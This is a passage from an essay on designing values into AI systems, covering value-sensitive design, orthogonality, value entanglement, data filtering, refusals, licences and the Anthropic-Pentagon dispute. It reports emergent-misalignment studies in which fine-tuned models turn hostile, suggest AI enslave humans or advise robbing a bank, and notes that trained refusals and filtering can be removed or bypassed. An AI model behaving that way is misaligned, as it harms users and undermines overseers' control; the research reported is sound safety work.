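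Some scholars of technology go further, arguing that technology and society continually shape each other and that values come out of this process, which they call "co-production". They argue that nobody can insert a value into a program, because a program contains instructions and only people hold values. For example, a social network's advertising auction can show an advert for science jobs to fewer women than men, even if the code never mentions gender, because other advertisers pay more to reach young women and so raise the price of showing them any advert. Rewriting the code might help, but the bias also depends on what advertisers want, and people's ideas of fairness may change too.

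Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, accept much of this. They consider an algorithm that looks for welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several conflicting mathematical measures of fairness, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in this setting. Even then, the result may be unfair if officials cannot overrule the algorithm or citizens cannot appeal. Kudina and van de Poel add that values both guide how people deal with technology and emerge from it.

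The co-production objection is persuasive against the idea that an engineer can install privacy as a component. It is less damaging to value-sensitive design, since designers can stop talking about "embedding" values and still ask whether low-resolution output would protect passengers. It also does little to support neutrality, because the code still helps to produce the outcome.

Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods for checking whether a design embodies the intended values. He prefers the term "design for privacy" to "privacy by design" because no design can resolve every privacy problem.

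### Few finished projects

Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that pursued several values throughout the design process and were then systematically evaluated. Most attention has gone to the early stages, such as eliciting values and handling conflicts between them. He gives no count, so it is unclear how rare the complete projects are.

In *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, Winkler (2023) counts more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into design. Yet in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen still treat it as an open research question how public bodies can build values into AI systems and check that they are there.

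The cookie project produced working software, and the trials improved it. But Friedman and colleagues don't report whether its users had more control over their data in the long run. There is therefore better evidence that the method uncovers concerns designers would have missed, as in the plaza, than that it leads to better products.

### Why learning systems need more

Umbrello and van de Poel think that value-sensitive design must be modified for AI systems, because systems that learn can acquire features their designers never intended. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to choose which tax returns to check. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. If the network learns from officials' past decisions, it may still reproduce their prejudices. Training it on which checks uncovered fraud may also produce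 a biased rule, one that nobody wrote and that nobody can find by inspecting the network.

A requirement about which data to use is therefore not enough. The designers could also train the network to choose a fair selection of cases as well as to catch fraud, but they would have to keep checking what it does. Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to the method:

- Designers should use norms written specifically for AI as the middle level of the hierarchy, for example that they should test a system in small steps before releasing it widely.
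- They should separate values that the system promotes, such as public health, from values that it must respect, such as fairness and human autonomy. The first kind sets goals to achieve as fully as possible, and the second sets limits.
- They should continue the process throughout the system's life, and redesign the system if it develops in an undesirable way.

The resulting process has four phases: analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements, and building and testing prototypes. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate it with Corona-Datenspende, a German app from 2020 that collected health data from volunteers' smartwatches to estimate the spread of Covid-19. The app replaced names with pseudonyms, but it recorded postcodes, which could lead to discrimination against neighbourhoods. An employer might also make a voluntary app compulsory in practice. Better code could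 not prevent that, and only trials with real users would show how people behave.

Umbrello and van de Poel applied the process to an existing app, so their example shows how to organise concerns about a system but does not show that their method would have produced a better one. The app also had a known purpose, an advantage that a general model lacks.

### Uses that nobody has chosen yet

*From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes value-sensitive design as a "top-down" process that starts with intended ethical effects and derives technical specifications from them. A developer of a general-purpose capability can't easily start with intended effects, because most of the uses and many of the stakeholders are unknown.

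In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel distinguishes two reasons why designers may not foresee a consequence. They may lack knowledge, which he calls epistemic ignorance, or the consequence may be indeterminate because it depends on choices that people have yet to make. He applies this distinction to AI systems that adapt, but indeterminacy is also a problem for a detector with fixed weights. When Redmon and Farhadi released YOLOv3 in 2018, they could have interviewed every police force and biologist in the country and learned a great deal about existing plans, but they still could not have learned how people would later decide to use it.

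Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that one could probably call every human an indirect stakeholder of some designs. They suggest giving priority to people whom a design affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. With a general detector, these groups could still include almost everyone who walks past a camera.

### Designing for kinds of use

One solution is to design for classes of use rather than individual uses. A detector's developer may not know which station will install it, but can predict that people will use it in public places, in cars and in wildlife surveys.

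This need not be too expensive. Suppose a developer identifies ten kinds of use, each affecting five groups of people, and interviews 30 people from each group, as Friedman's team did for each condition in the plaza study. At about ten pages per transcript, the 1,500 interviews would produce about 15,000 pages to read. This is too much for most university laboratories, but it would cost a tiny fraction of what companies spend on building a leading model.

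UrbanSim, another of Friedman and colleagues' projects, suggests what the developer might do with the results. The program simulates how a city would grow over twenty years or more under different policies. Residents disagree about what matters, so the designers committed to only three values: fairness, accountability and support for democracy. Users choose among many other measures, such as how much farmland the city would lose. Fairness still had technical consequences. To avoid favouring drivers over pedestrians, the program had to model walking, which requires a much finer map.

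A detector's developer could similarly pick a few values that matter in most uses, such as detecting all groups of people equally well, and implement them through data filtering or further training. But a detector's users have much less in common than UrbanSim's, who are all planning cities. Requiring equal accuracy can therefore harm the people it is meant to protect. For example, better detection of wheelchair users makes a car safer for them but also makes them easier to track.

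Value-sensitive design becomes easier as the class of uses becomes more specific. Capasso and Umbrello (2022) applied a version of the method to Amazon's general assistant, Alexa, but considered only its personalised health suggestions, so they could ask what good and harm those suggestions might do. OlmoEarth's developers also narrowed the range of uses when they built a model of satellite images for environmental and humanitarian work. A developer who wants a capability to remain fully general cannot narrow its uses in this way.

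### Leaving it to the deployer

The deployer could also carry out the method. The railway company knows where its cameras are, who will watch the screens and what the guards may do with the pictures, and it can interview passengers. If Kudina and van de Poel are right that fairness depends on an organisation's staff and rules, much of the design work can only happen within the organisation.

However, deployers inherit the detector's weaknesses, such as a failure to notice dark-skinned passengers, and many lack the money or skill to retrain it.

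The plaza study also suggests that deployers may underestimate people's objections to being filmed. The deployer is usually the watcher, and the men watching the screen were less concerned than the men in the plaza. The study compared individuals, not organisations, but a company that profits from its cameras seems at least as likely to make this mistake. Someone would have to make sure that deployers consult the people they film.

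Deployers working separately can also miss the combined effect of many cameras. If each consults only its own visitors, none will ask people how they feel about being visible to one camera or another all day.

### Repeating the method after release

Umbrello and van de Poel propose continuing value-sensitive design throughout a system's life. This is the best answer to indeterminacy, because designers can respond to uses as they appear. Van de Poel adds that people should be able to reverse a system's development. For example, an AI system could store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can restore one if it changes for the worse.

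How well this works depends on how the model is released. A company that hosts its model can monitor its use and replace it for everyone at once, while a developer that has published the weights can do neither. Monitoring customers closely to protect the privacy of passers-by also reduces the customers' own privacy.

In 2025 and 2026, there were still few published projects that applied the whole value-sensitive design method to a foundation model, meaning a large model that others adapt to many tasks. Some research covers part of the method. The benchmark JobBench, for example, started from a survey of what workers wanted to hand over to AI, which is an empirical investigation of direct stakeholders. The benchmark can influence what developers aim for, but it doesn't turn the workers' wishes into a design.

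A recent experiment shows why such investigations need to continue once a model is in use. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or advocate any values, as a designer might to protect users' autonomy. Yet people who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

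The shift in priorities was small and brief, and it wasn't necessarily a loss of autonomy. But the instruction to the chatbots did not prevent it, and participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities would shift. A developer who relied on the instruction, or on asking users whether they liked the chatbot, would have missed the shift. The people with the dilemmas are the indirect stakeholders, and a full value-sensitive project would also ask what they thought of the advice.

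## Shaping later use through the model itself

The designers of a station's camera system can write a rule against identifying passengers because they know what the system is for. The developer of a general model would have to build a similar preference into the model's weights, and it would have to apply to uses nobody has described yet and survive whatever people later do to the model. Building in the preference is easier if the model's values and abilities are separate, because the developer can then change one and keep the other, but this separation would also make the values easier for everyone else to change.

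### Can goals and abilities vary independently?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, the best-known version of the idea that intelligence and goals are separate. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming unintelligent might not stay intelligent.

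In Bostrom's view, a very intelligent machine could discover what is morally right and still not do it. He can appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't need Hume to be right, because the machine could have a stronger desire to do something else. He also cites Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

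The orthogonality thesis gives little support to the neutrality thesis, although it sounds like the instrumentalist claim that tools can serve any end. It concerns agents with goals of their own, and an object detector has none. It also concerns which agents are possible, not which ones a particular training method produces. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build.

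Developers need a more practical claim, which Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the "simple thesis": engineers can first work out how to give a machine values, then choose which values to load. Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher, doubts this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much happiness as possible. Such a program may therefore be easier to align with utilitarianism than with a theory on which individuals have rights that no amount of total happiness can override. If so, the way the program is built favours one moral theory before anyone has chosen it. Gabriel gives no experimental evidence for this and presents it only as a possibility.

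One experiment suggests that a moral constraint can be added to such a program quite cleanly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "open door", and labelled what happens in them as morally good or bad. Their agent estimated how much reward each command would bring. A separate language model, which had learned everyday moral judgements, checked the same commands, and the program marked down any that looked immoral:

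adjusted estimate = expected reward − penalty (if the moral model flags the command)

The agents then behaved less immorally and scored about as well as before. The researchers built values and ability as separate parts in this system, so anyone who runs the program can set the penalty to zero. The agents also completed only a small part of the games, so the experiment can't show what a highly skilled player would do. Such a player might find harmful moves that the moral model fails to flag.

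### Learning facts and values from the same text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models learn knowledge and values together, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He starts from the frame problem, which is that it is impossible to check every consequence of every option before acting. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to compare. Anything intelligent must therefore ignore nearly all of its options from the start. Living things do this through their values, which direct an animal's attention to things like food and predators.

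According to Heylighen, a language model avoids the frame problem by producing plausible continuations of human text, and human authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will produce a word like "wrong" for the same reason that it gets facts right. If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not propose people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step.

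Heylighen is probably right that a language model picks up values nobody chose to give it. This counts against the view that developers start with a value-free ability and add values later. But the frame problem only shows that a model needs some way to tell what is relevant, which is different from telling what is moral. Someone planning a burglary has to ignore as many irrelevant possibilities as someone planning a birthday party. Heylighen himself wants developers to add guardrails because users may ask for help with bombs or blackmail, and a model would need far fewer guardrails if plausibility were enough to keep it ethical.

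### When a good deed improves the grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested how much language models mix up different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's moral and grammatical ratings of these 68 sentences were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). A second set of 68 sentences had correct grammar but mentioned an irrelevant object of varying price. In one, the narrator donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which is either a $25 Casio or something much more expensive.

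Many models gave better marks for grammar to better deeds. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave 9.29 to an equally flawless one about paying for clean water. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed the quality they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed people's moral ratings instead:

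| Model | Grammar ratings: match with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: match with morality | Economic ratings: match with price | Economic ratings: match with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The influence went only one way. Moral ratings closely matched the human ones and ignored both grammar and price.

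The economic results are less convincing than the grammatical ones. The prompt was for the economic value of each sentence, so a model's rating could reasonably have reflected what a donated kidney is worth rather than what the watch costs. Cho and colleagues also had no human economic ratings for comparison.

To find the cause, they compared a model's internal activity on 48 sentences about good deeds with its activity on 48 about bad ones. The average difference gave them a "direction" for moral value. When they reversed the activity along that direction in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings came closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. As one would expect, its moral judgements got worse, and their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of moral scenarios.

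Models without any post-training already had this mixture, so developers' rewards did not create it. Cho and colleagues suspect that it arises because words like "good" have many uses. This supports Heylighen's claim that values come with the text. But the study is also evidence that values can be separated from capabilities, since removing moral information improved another ability, and some models hardly mixed morality with grammar.

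### Narrow training, broad effects

A more alarming kind of entanglement appears in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Its answer to a request for philosophical thoughts included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment".

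*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the experiment as finding that the broader change did not arise when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. So a model can learn to write the same insecure code with or without the broader change, depending on what the examples imply about why someone is writing it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then found the effect well beyond programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the cause can't just be that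 fine-tuning erases refusals.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model, using a tool that breaks its activity into features that each respond to a recognisable theme. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. This suggests that the bad examples strengthened a character the model had already learned to imitate, rather than teaching it many separate vices.

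*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. After training on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in one of the normal models raised the rate to 62%, and weakening another lowered it to about 1% in some misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. This casts doubt on Heylighen's expectation that human writing makes unethical continuations improbable, since a model that learns from novels also learns how villains talk.

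Training on the stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, though. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the form of the examples matters as well as their content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary forgetting, in which any new training weakens what the model learned in post-training.

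Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules, hoping to teach a model to give risky financial advice without changing its behavior elsewhere. None did noticeably better than the others. The damage varied across questions, however, and its size is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured damage changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, 4% to 18% of the misaligned models' answers were incoherent.

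These experiments are better evidence that a model's values are linked to one another than that they are linked to its abilities. The fine-tuned models could mostly still write sensible answers, but their behavior changed across many subjects. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because different kinds of good and bad are already close together inside the model, though they have not tested this explanation.

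The main problem for a developer is how easily a model can be changed. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand careless answers about car repair could unintentionally remove the good conduct that the developer built in. In van de Poel's terms, the model would disembody the values behind that conduct. Repair can be just as easy. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But this only helps if whoever controls the model notices the problem and wants to fix it.

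### Leaving a capability out

If a model's values are so easy to change, a developer may do better to limit what the model can do. The simplest way is to leave out the unwanted ability from the start. A developer who objects to crowd surveillance could train a detector without the label "person", instead of adding code that deletes the boxes it draws around people. A user who wanted the label back would then have to collect pictures of people and train the detector on them. This is more work than removing a line of code, though pictures of people are among the easiest to find.

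Limits on a model's input last longer. The satellite model OlmoEarth cannot recognise faces because its images are too coarse, and retraining it on the same images would not change that. But few abilities depend so directly on image resolution.

A language model's abilities with viruses or chemicals come from passages scattered across hundreds of millions of documents, so its developer can't remove them by deleting a label from a list. The developer can try to erase the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning, but so far the knowledge has tended to return quickly with further training. The alternative is to remove the passages before training begins.

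### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They used general facts, such as how viruses spread and how laboratories modify them, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. A language model listed suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. In the strictest version, the team removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. This review used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

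The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On the standard multiple-choice test for such knowledge, choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a second test that scored each possible answer separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

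The effect was also fairly durable. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The best earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but made no difference to the filtered models.

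Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that training for longer would cost little. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material, since creating the harmless research data and its tests cost more than $200,000. Their argument is plausible for a lone amateur but much less so for a government laboratory.

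O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common sense, reading comprehension, and school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because those subjects overlap with the material they had filtered out. Vaccine researchers would probably notice the missing knowledge. In Klenk's terms, filtering removes an affordance both for people who would use it well and for people who would misuse it.

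A more basic limit is that the method removes knowledge but not the ability to use it. The filtered models did well on questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a filtered model may find information that was filtered out of its training data. Adding a post-training method that disrupts the processing of harmful text helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the passages.

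Even so, filtering changes a model much more than the privacy step changed the imaginary detector. A filtered model embodies safety by the intention test, because its makers removed the documents to make it safer and the removal works. It also differs from an unfiltered model by the affordance test, because restoring the knowledge takes effort and data.

### Finer filters and larger models

Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities to remove, so they tried to produce models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on medical licensing questions and only slightly worse than normal on biology.

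Rathi and Radford measure the loss as wasted training computation. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the leading systems are so much larger that the trend might not continue. Restoring the medical knowledge after filtering took 13 times as much text as restoring it after a leading unlearning method.

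In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from it during pre-training. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

The evidence is thinner for models that process something other than human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. Further training on those genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to limit. But nobody knows how strong those abilities would have been if the developers had included the genomes from the start.

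Filtering is a general-purpose technique. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could help censors, points out that a government could use keyword filters to keep a model from learning about a historical event, and classifiers to remove whole viewpoints. A government that filtered what is publicly available online could even influence foreign models without their developers' knowledge. A defender of the neutrality thesis could fairly say that the filter itself is neutral, since it can remove mentions of a pathogen or a massacre, and that the values lie in its list of terms.

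### Knowledge is not a preference

These experiments all made a model ignorant of a subject, no matter who was asking, but did not give it a preference among uses. Researchers have had worse results when they tried to prevent bad conduct by filtering out toxic or harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two such projects, in which the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones, even after safety training.

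They suggest that the difference lies in what the filter targets. Precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, comes from a few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, needs no special knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost any text. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This hypothesis fits the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand examples were enough to change a model's conduct.

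Rathi and Radford's results show how far a model's lack of knowledge can substitute for a preference to decline. They trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. Models whose training data had individual words removed learned this very well, declining medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model. Models whose data had whole documents removed learned it badly, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

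This is probably because the successful models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They had more trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A model like this can decline a whole subject, but it has little basis for helping a doctor while refusing a poisoner who asks about the same subject.

### Training a model to decline

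Post-training can draw that distinction because the model keeps its knowledge while learning which requests to refuse. Refusals are therefore the closest thing a general model has to a preference among uses. They are also easy to separate from ability, since the version of GPT-4o without safety training was still a capable assistant. Wang and colleagues did not find it generally malicious, but it failed about 7% of their test, in a few areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable person.

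Because refusals are separable, they last only if someone maintains them. People can remove them from an open-weight model. Deployers may also weaken them by accident. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning may reduce a model's caution.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a compromise between refusing and forgetting. Hazardous material is paired with a hidden marker during training, and the model learns to use that knowledge when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. A laboratory with good reasons could then get answers that the public could not. But the company's software has to add the marker where users can't, so the scheme suits a hosted model much better than one with published weights.

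### What a model can tell about its user

A model can refuse a harmful use only if its input gives some sign of that use, and an object detector's input gives almost none. YOLOv3 receives only the pixels of an image. A frame from a railway's safety camera may be identical to one from a stalker's camera, and nothing in it shows how someone will use the bounding boxes the detector produces. The developer can make the detector less accurate at finding people or small objects, but cannot limit that change to harmful uses.

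A user's request to a language model often reveals their purpose, so the model can help someone count the passengers on a platform but refuse to help someone follow a former girlfriend from camera to camera. Models that accept both pictures and text can do the same with photographs, because the user has to say what they want to know.

But this advantage disappears when the request is as general as the capability. Tracking code, for example, can follow a horse or a person. If the user doesn't mention which, the model has no more information than the detector does. Suppose 1,000 people ask for such code, 100 of them want to spy on someone, and 30 of those 100 say so. If the model refuses only those 30, the other 70 still get the code, as may any of the 30 who rephrase the request. Refusing everyone stops all 100 but also turns away 900 people with acceptable reasons.

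The model could ask what the code is for, but a spy could lie about the purpose. A model working as an agent inside a company's computer system may have better evidence, such as the names of the cameras or a file of employees' faces, and could refuse a job that sounded innocent in the request. The developer would then have to train the model to look for such signs in its customers' files, and some customers with nothing to hide would object. Even then, a refusal would not affect code that someone else had already written, or the detector that the code uses.

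## Shaping later use through access, licences and contracts

A developer that cannot train the right preferences into a model can still decide who gets the model and on what terms. How well this works depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights, because after publication it can do little to enforce its terms except object or sue.

### Who holds the weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. If a customer asks for code to follow one woman from camera to camera, a program can flag the request, and the developer can close the account and train the next version of the model to refuse similar requests from everyone. The commercial version of Claude has such safeguards, which can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal court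 for the Northern District of California in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The developer still sees only what passes through its service, not what the customer does with the code afterwards. A customer who loses one account may open another or buy access from a reseller.

The same ruling describes an arrangement between hosting a model and publishing it. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplies each model but cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

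| | Hosted service | Claude Gov | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see how people use the model? | Yes, within the service | No | No |
| Can it block a request? | Yes | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Only through trained refusals, which users can remove |
| Can it change the model? | Yes, for everyone | Only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon tests first | No, though it can publish a new one |
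| Can it cut off a user? | Yes | It can stop supplying new models | No |
| What do its rules rest on? | Terms of service and technical control | A contract | A licence |

### Licences that restrict use

Ordinary open-source licences set terms for copying and sharing software but don't restrict what people use it for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, rules out licences that exclude any field of work. The licence for YOLO11, the detector that the feral horse researchers used, gives armies and biologists the same rights and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code.

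*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for licences that let developers forbid particular uses and make the prohibition legally enforceable. The people who created the data could also help decide which uses to forbid. These "responsible AI licences" usually permit people to use a model only if they avoid a list of harmful uses. Many also require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to attach the same restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under such a licence in 2022.

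McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with these clauses by the end of 2023. They interviewed people who use the licences and sorted the clauses into groups. They concluded that the licences need standard wording, because many slightly different terms confuse users, but that some fields, such as medicine, also need their own restrictions.

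The figure of 40,000 counts the repositories that adopted these licences, but doesn't show whether users follow the terms. Many of the repositories probably hold altered copies of a few popular models whose licences required the same terms, so the figure also overstates how many people chose to restrict use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that people lack adequate tools for checking whether users follow these clauses. This is a serious gap, because a developer can't enforce a licence against someone it doesn't know about.

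Even a developer that discovers a violation may have a weak case. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, since no human author wrote them. If so, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. They found that companies had suspended some accounts but that no developer had sought damages or a court order over a breach of its terms of use.

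Licences still influence people who have lawyers and reputations to protect. A large hospital will probably not build a product on a model whose licence forbids medical use, even if the developer would never sue.

### Llama and two militaries

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models under its own licence. The acceptable-use policy for the 2023 and 2024 versions forbade many uses, including espionage and "military, warfare" applications. The licence also protected Meta's business by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

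In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's main research academy, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised, and suggested that so little data could not have added much. Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was, so the case is better evidence that Meta's terms failed to prevent this use than that Llama gave China an important military advantage.

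Three days after the report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made similar exceptions for four allied countries.

The policy therefore hindered the American contractors more than the Chinese researchers. The contractors needed Meta's permission because Meta could easily have sued or at least embarrassed them, while the researchers in China needed only a copy of the weights. Duke's and Microsoft's withdrawal of their datasets had the same weakness, because anyone who already had a copy could still use it.

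### Are the terms part of the design?

Van de Poel treats the use plan as part of the artefact. If an acceptable-use policy belongs to that plan, a developer that writes one after training has ended is still designing the model.

Some terms fit this description well. According to a description quoted by the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A warning that a model is too unreliable to select targets is like a warning that a ladder will not hold two people, because users need the information to use the product properly.

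Other terms are more like conditions of sale than parts of the model. Llama's weights did not become any better suited to war when Meta made its exception for American contractors. If the policy were part of the artefact, the announcement would have changed Llama without changing its files, and identical copies in Virginia and Beijing would have been different artefacts. Van de Poel could accept this, since he already allows people to redesign a thing by giving it a new use plan. But by his reasoning, the ChatBIT team also redesigned Llama, as successfully as Meta did.

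Treating a prohibition as an embodied value raises a further difficulty. On van de Poel and Kroes's test, a thing embodies peace only if its designed properties can contribute to it. A clause forbidding military use contributes to peace if people obey it, but it would work equally well attached to a spreadsheet, so its effect does not depend on the AI system's design. It seems more accurate to locate the value in the agreement between the developer and its users. A defender of the neutrality thesis can accept this, because nobody denies that contracts can serve moral ends.

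A developer can therefore pursue the same value through a contract or a trained refusal. A customer who breaks the contract still has a fully working model, whereas a trained refusal makes the model less useful for the forbidden task. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract, but the appeals court also relied in its decision on what Anthropic trains into the model.

### "Any lawful use"

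American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were already looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first objection is mainly about the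 model's abilities, so better models might resolve it, but the second would apply even to a perfect model.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The federal court for the Northern District of California remarked that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply chain risk.

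Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic said this cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

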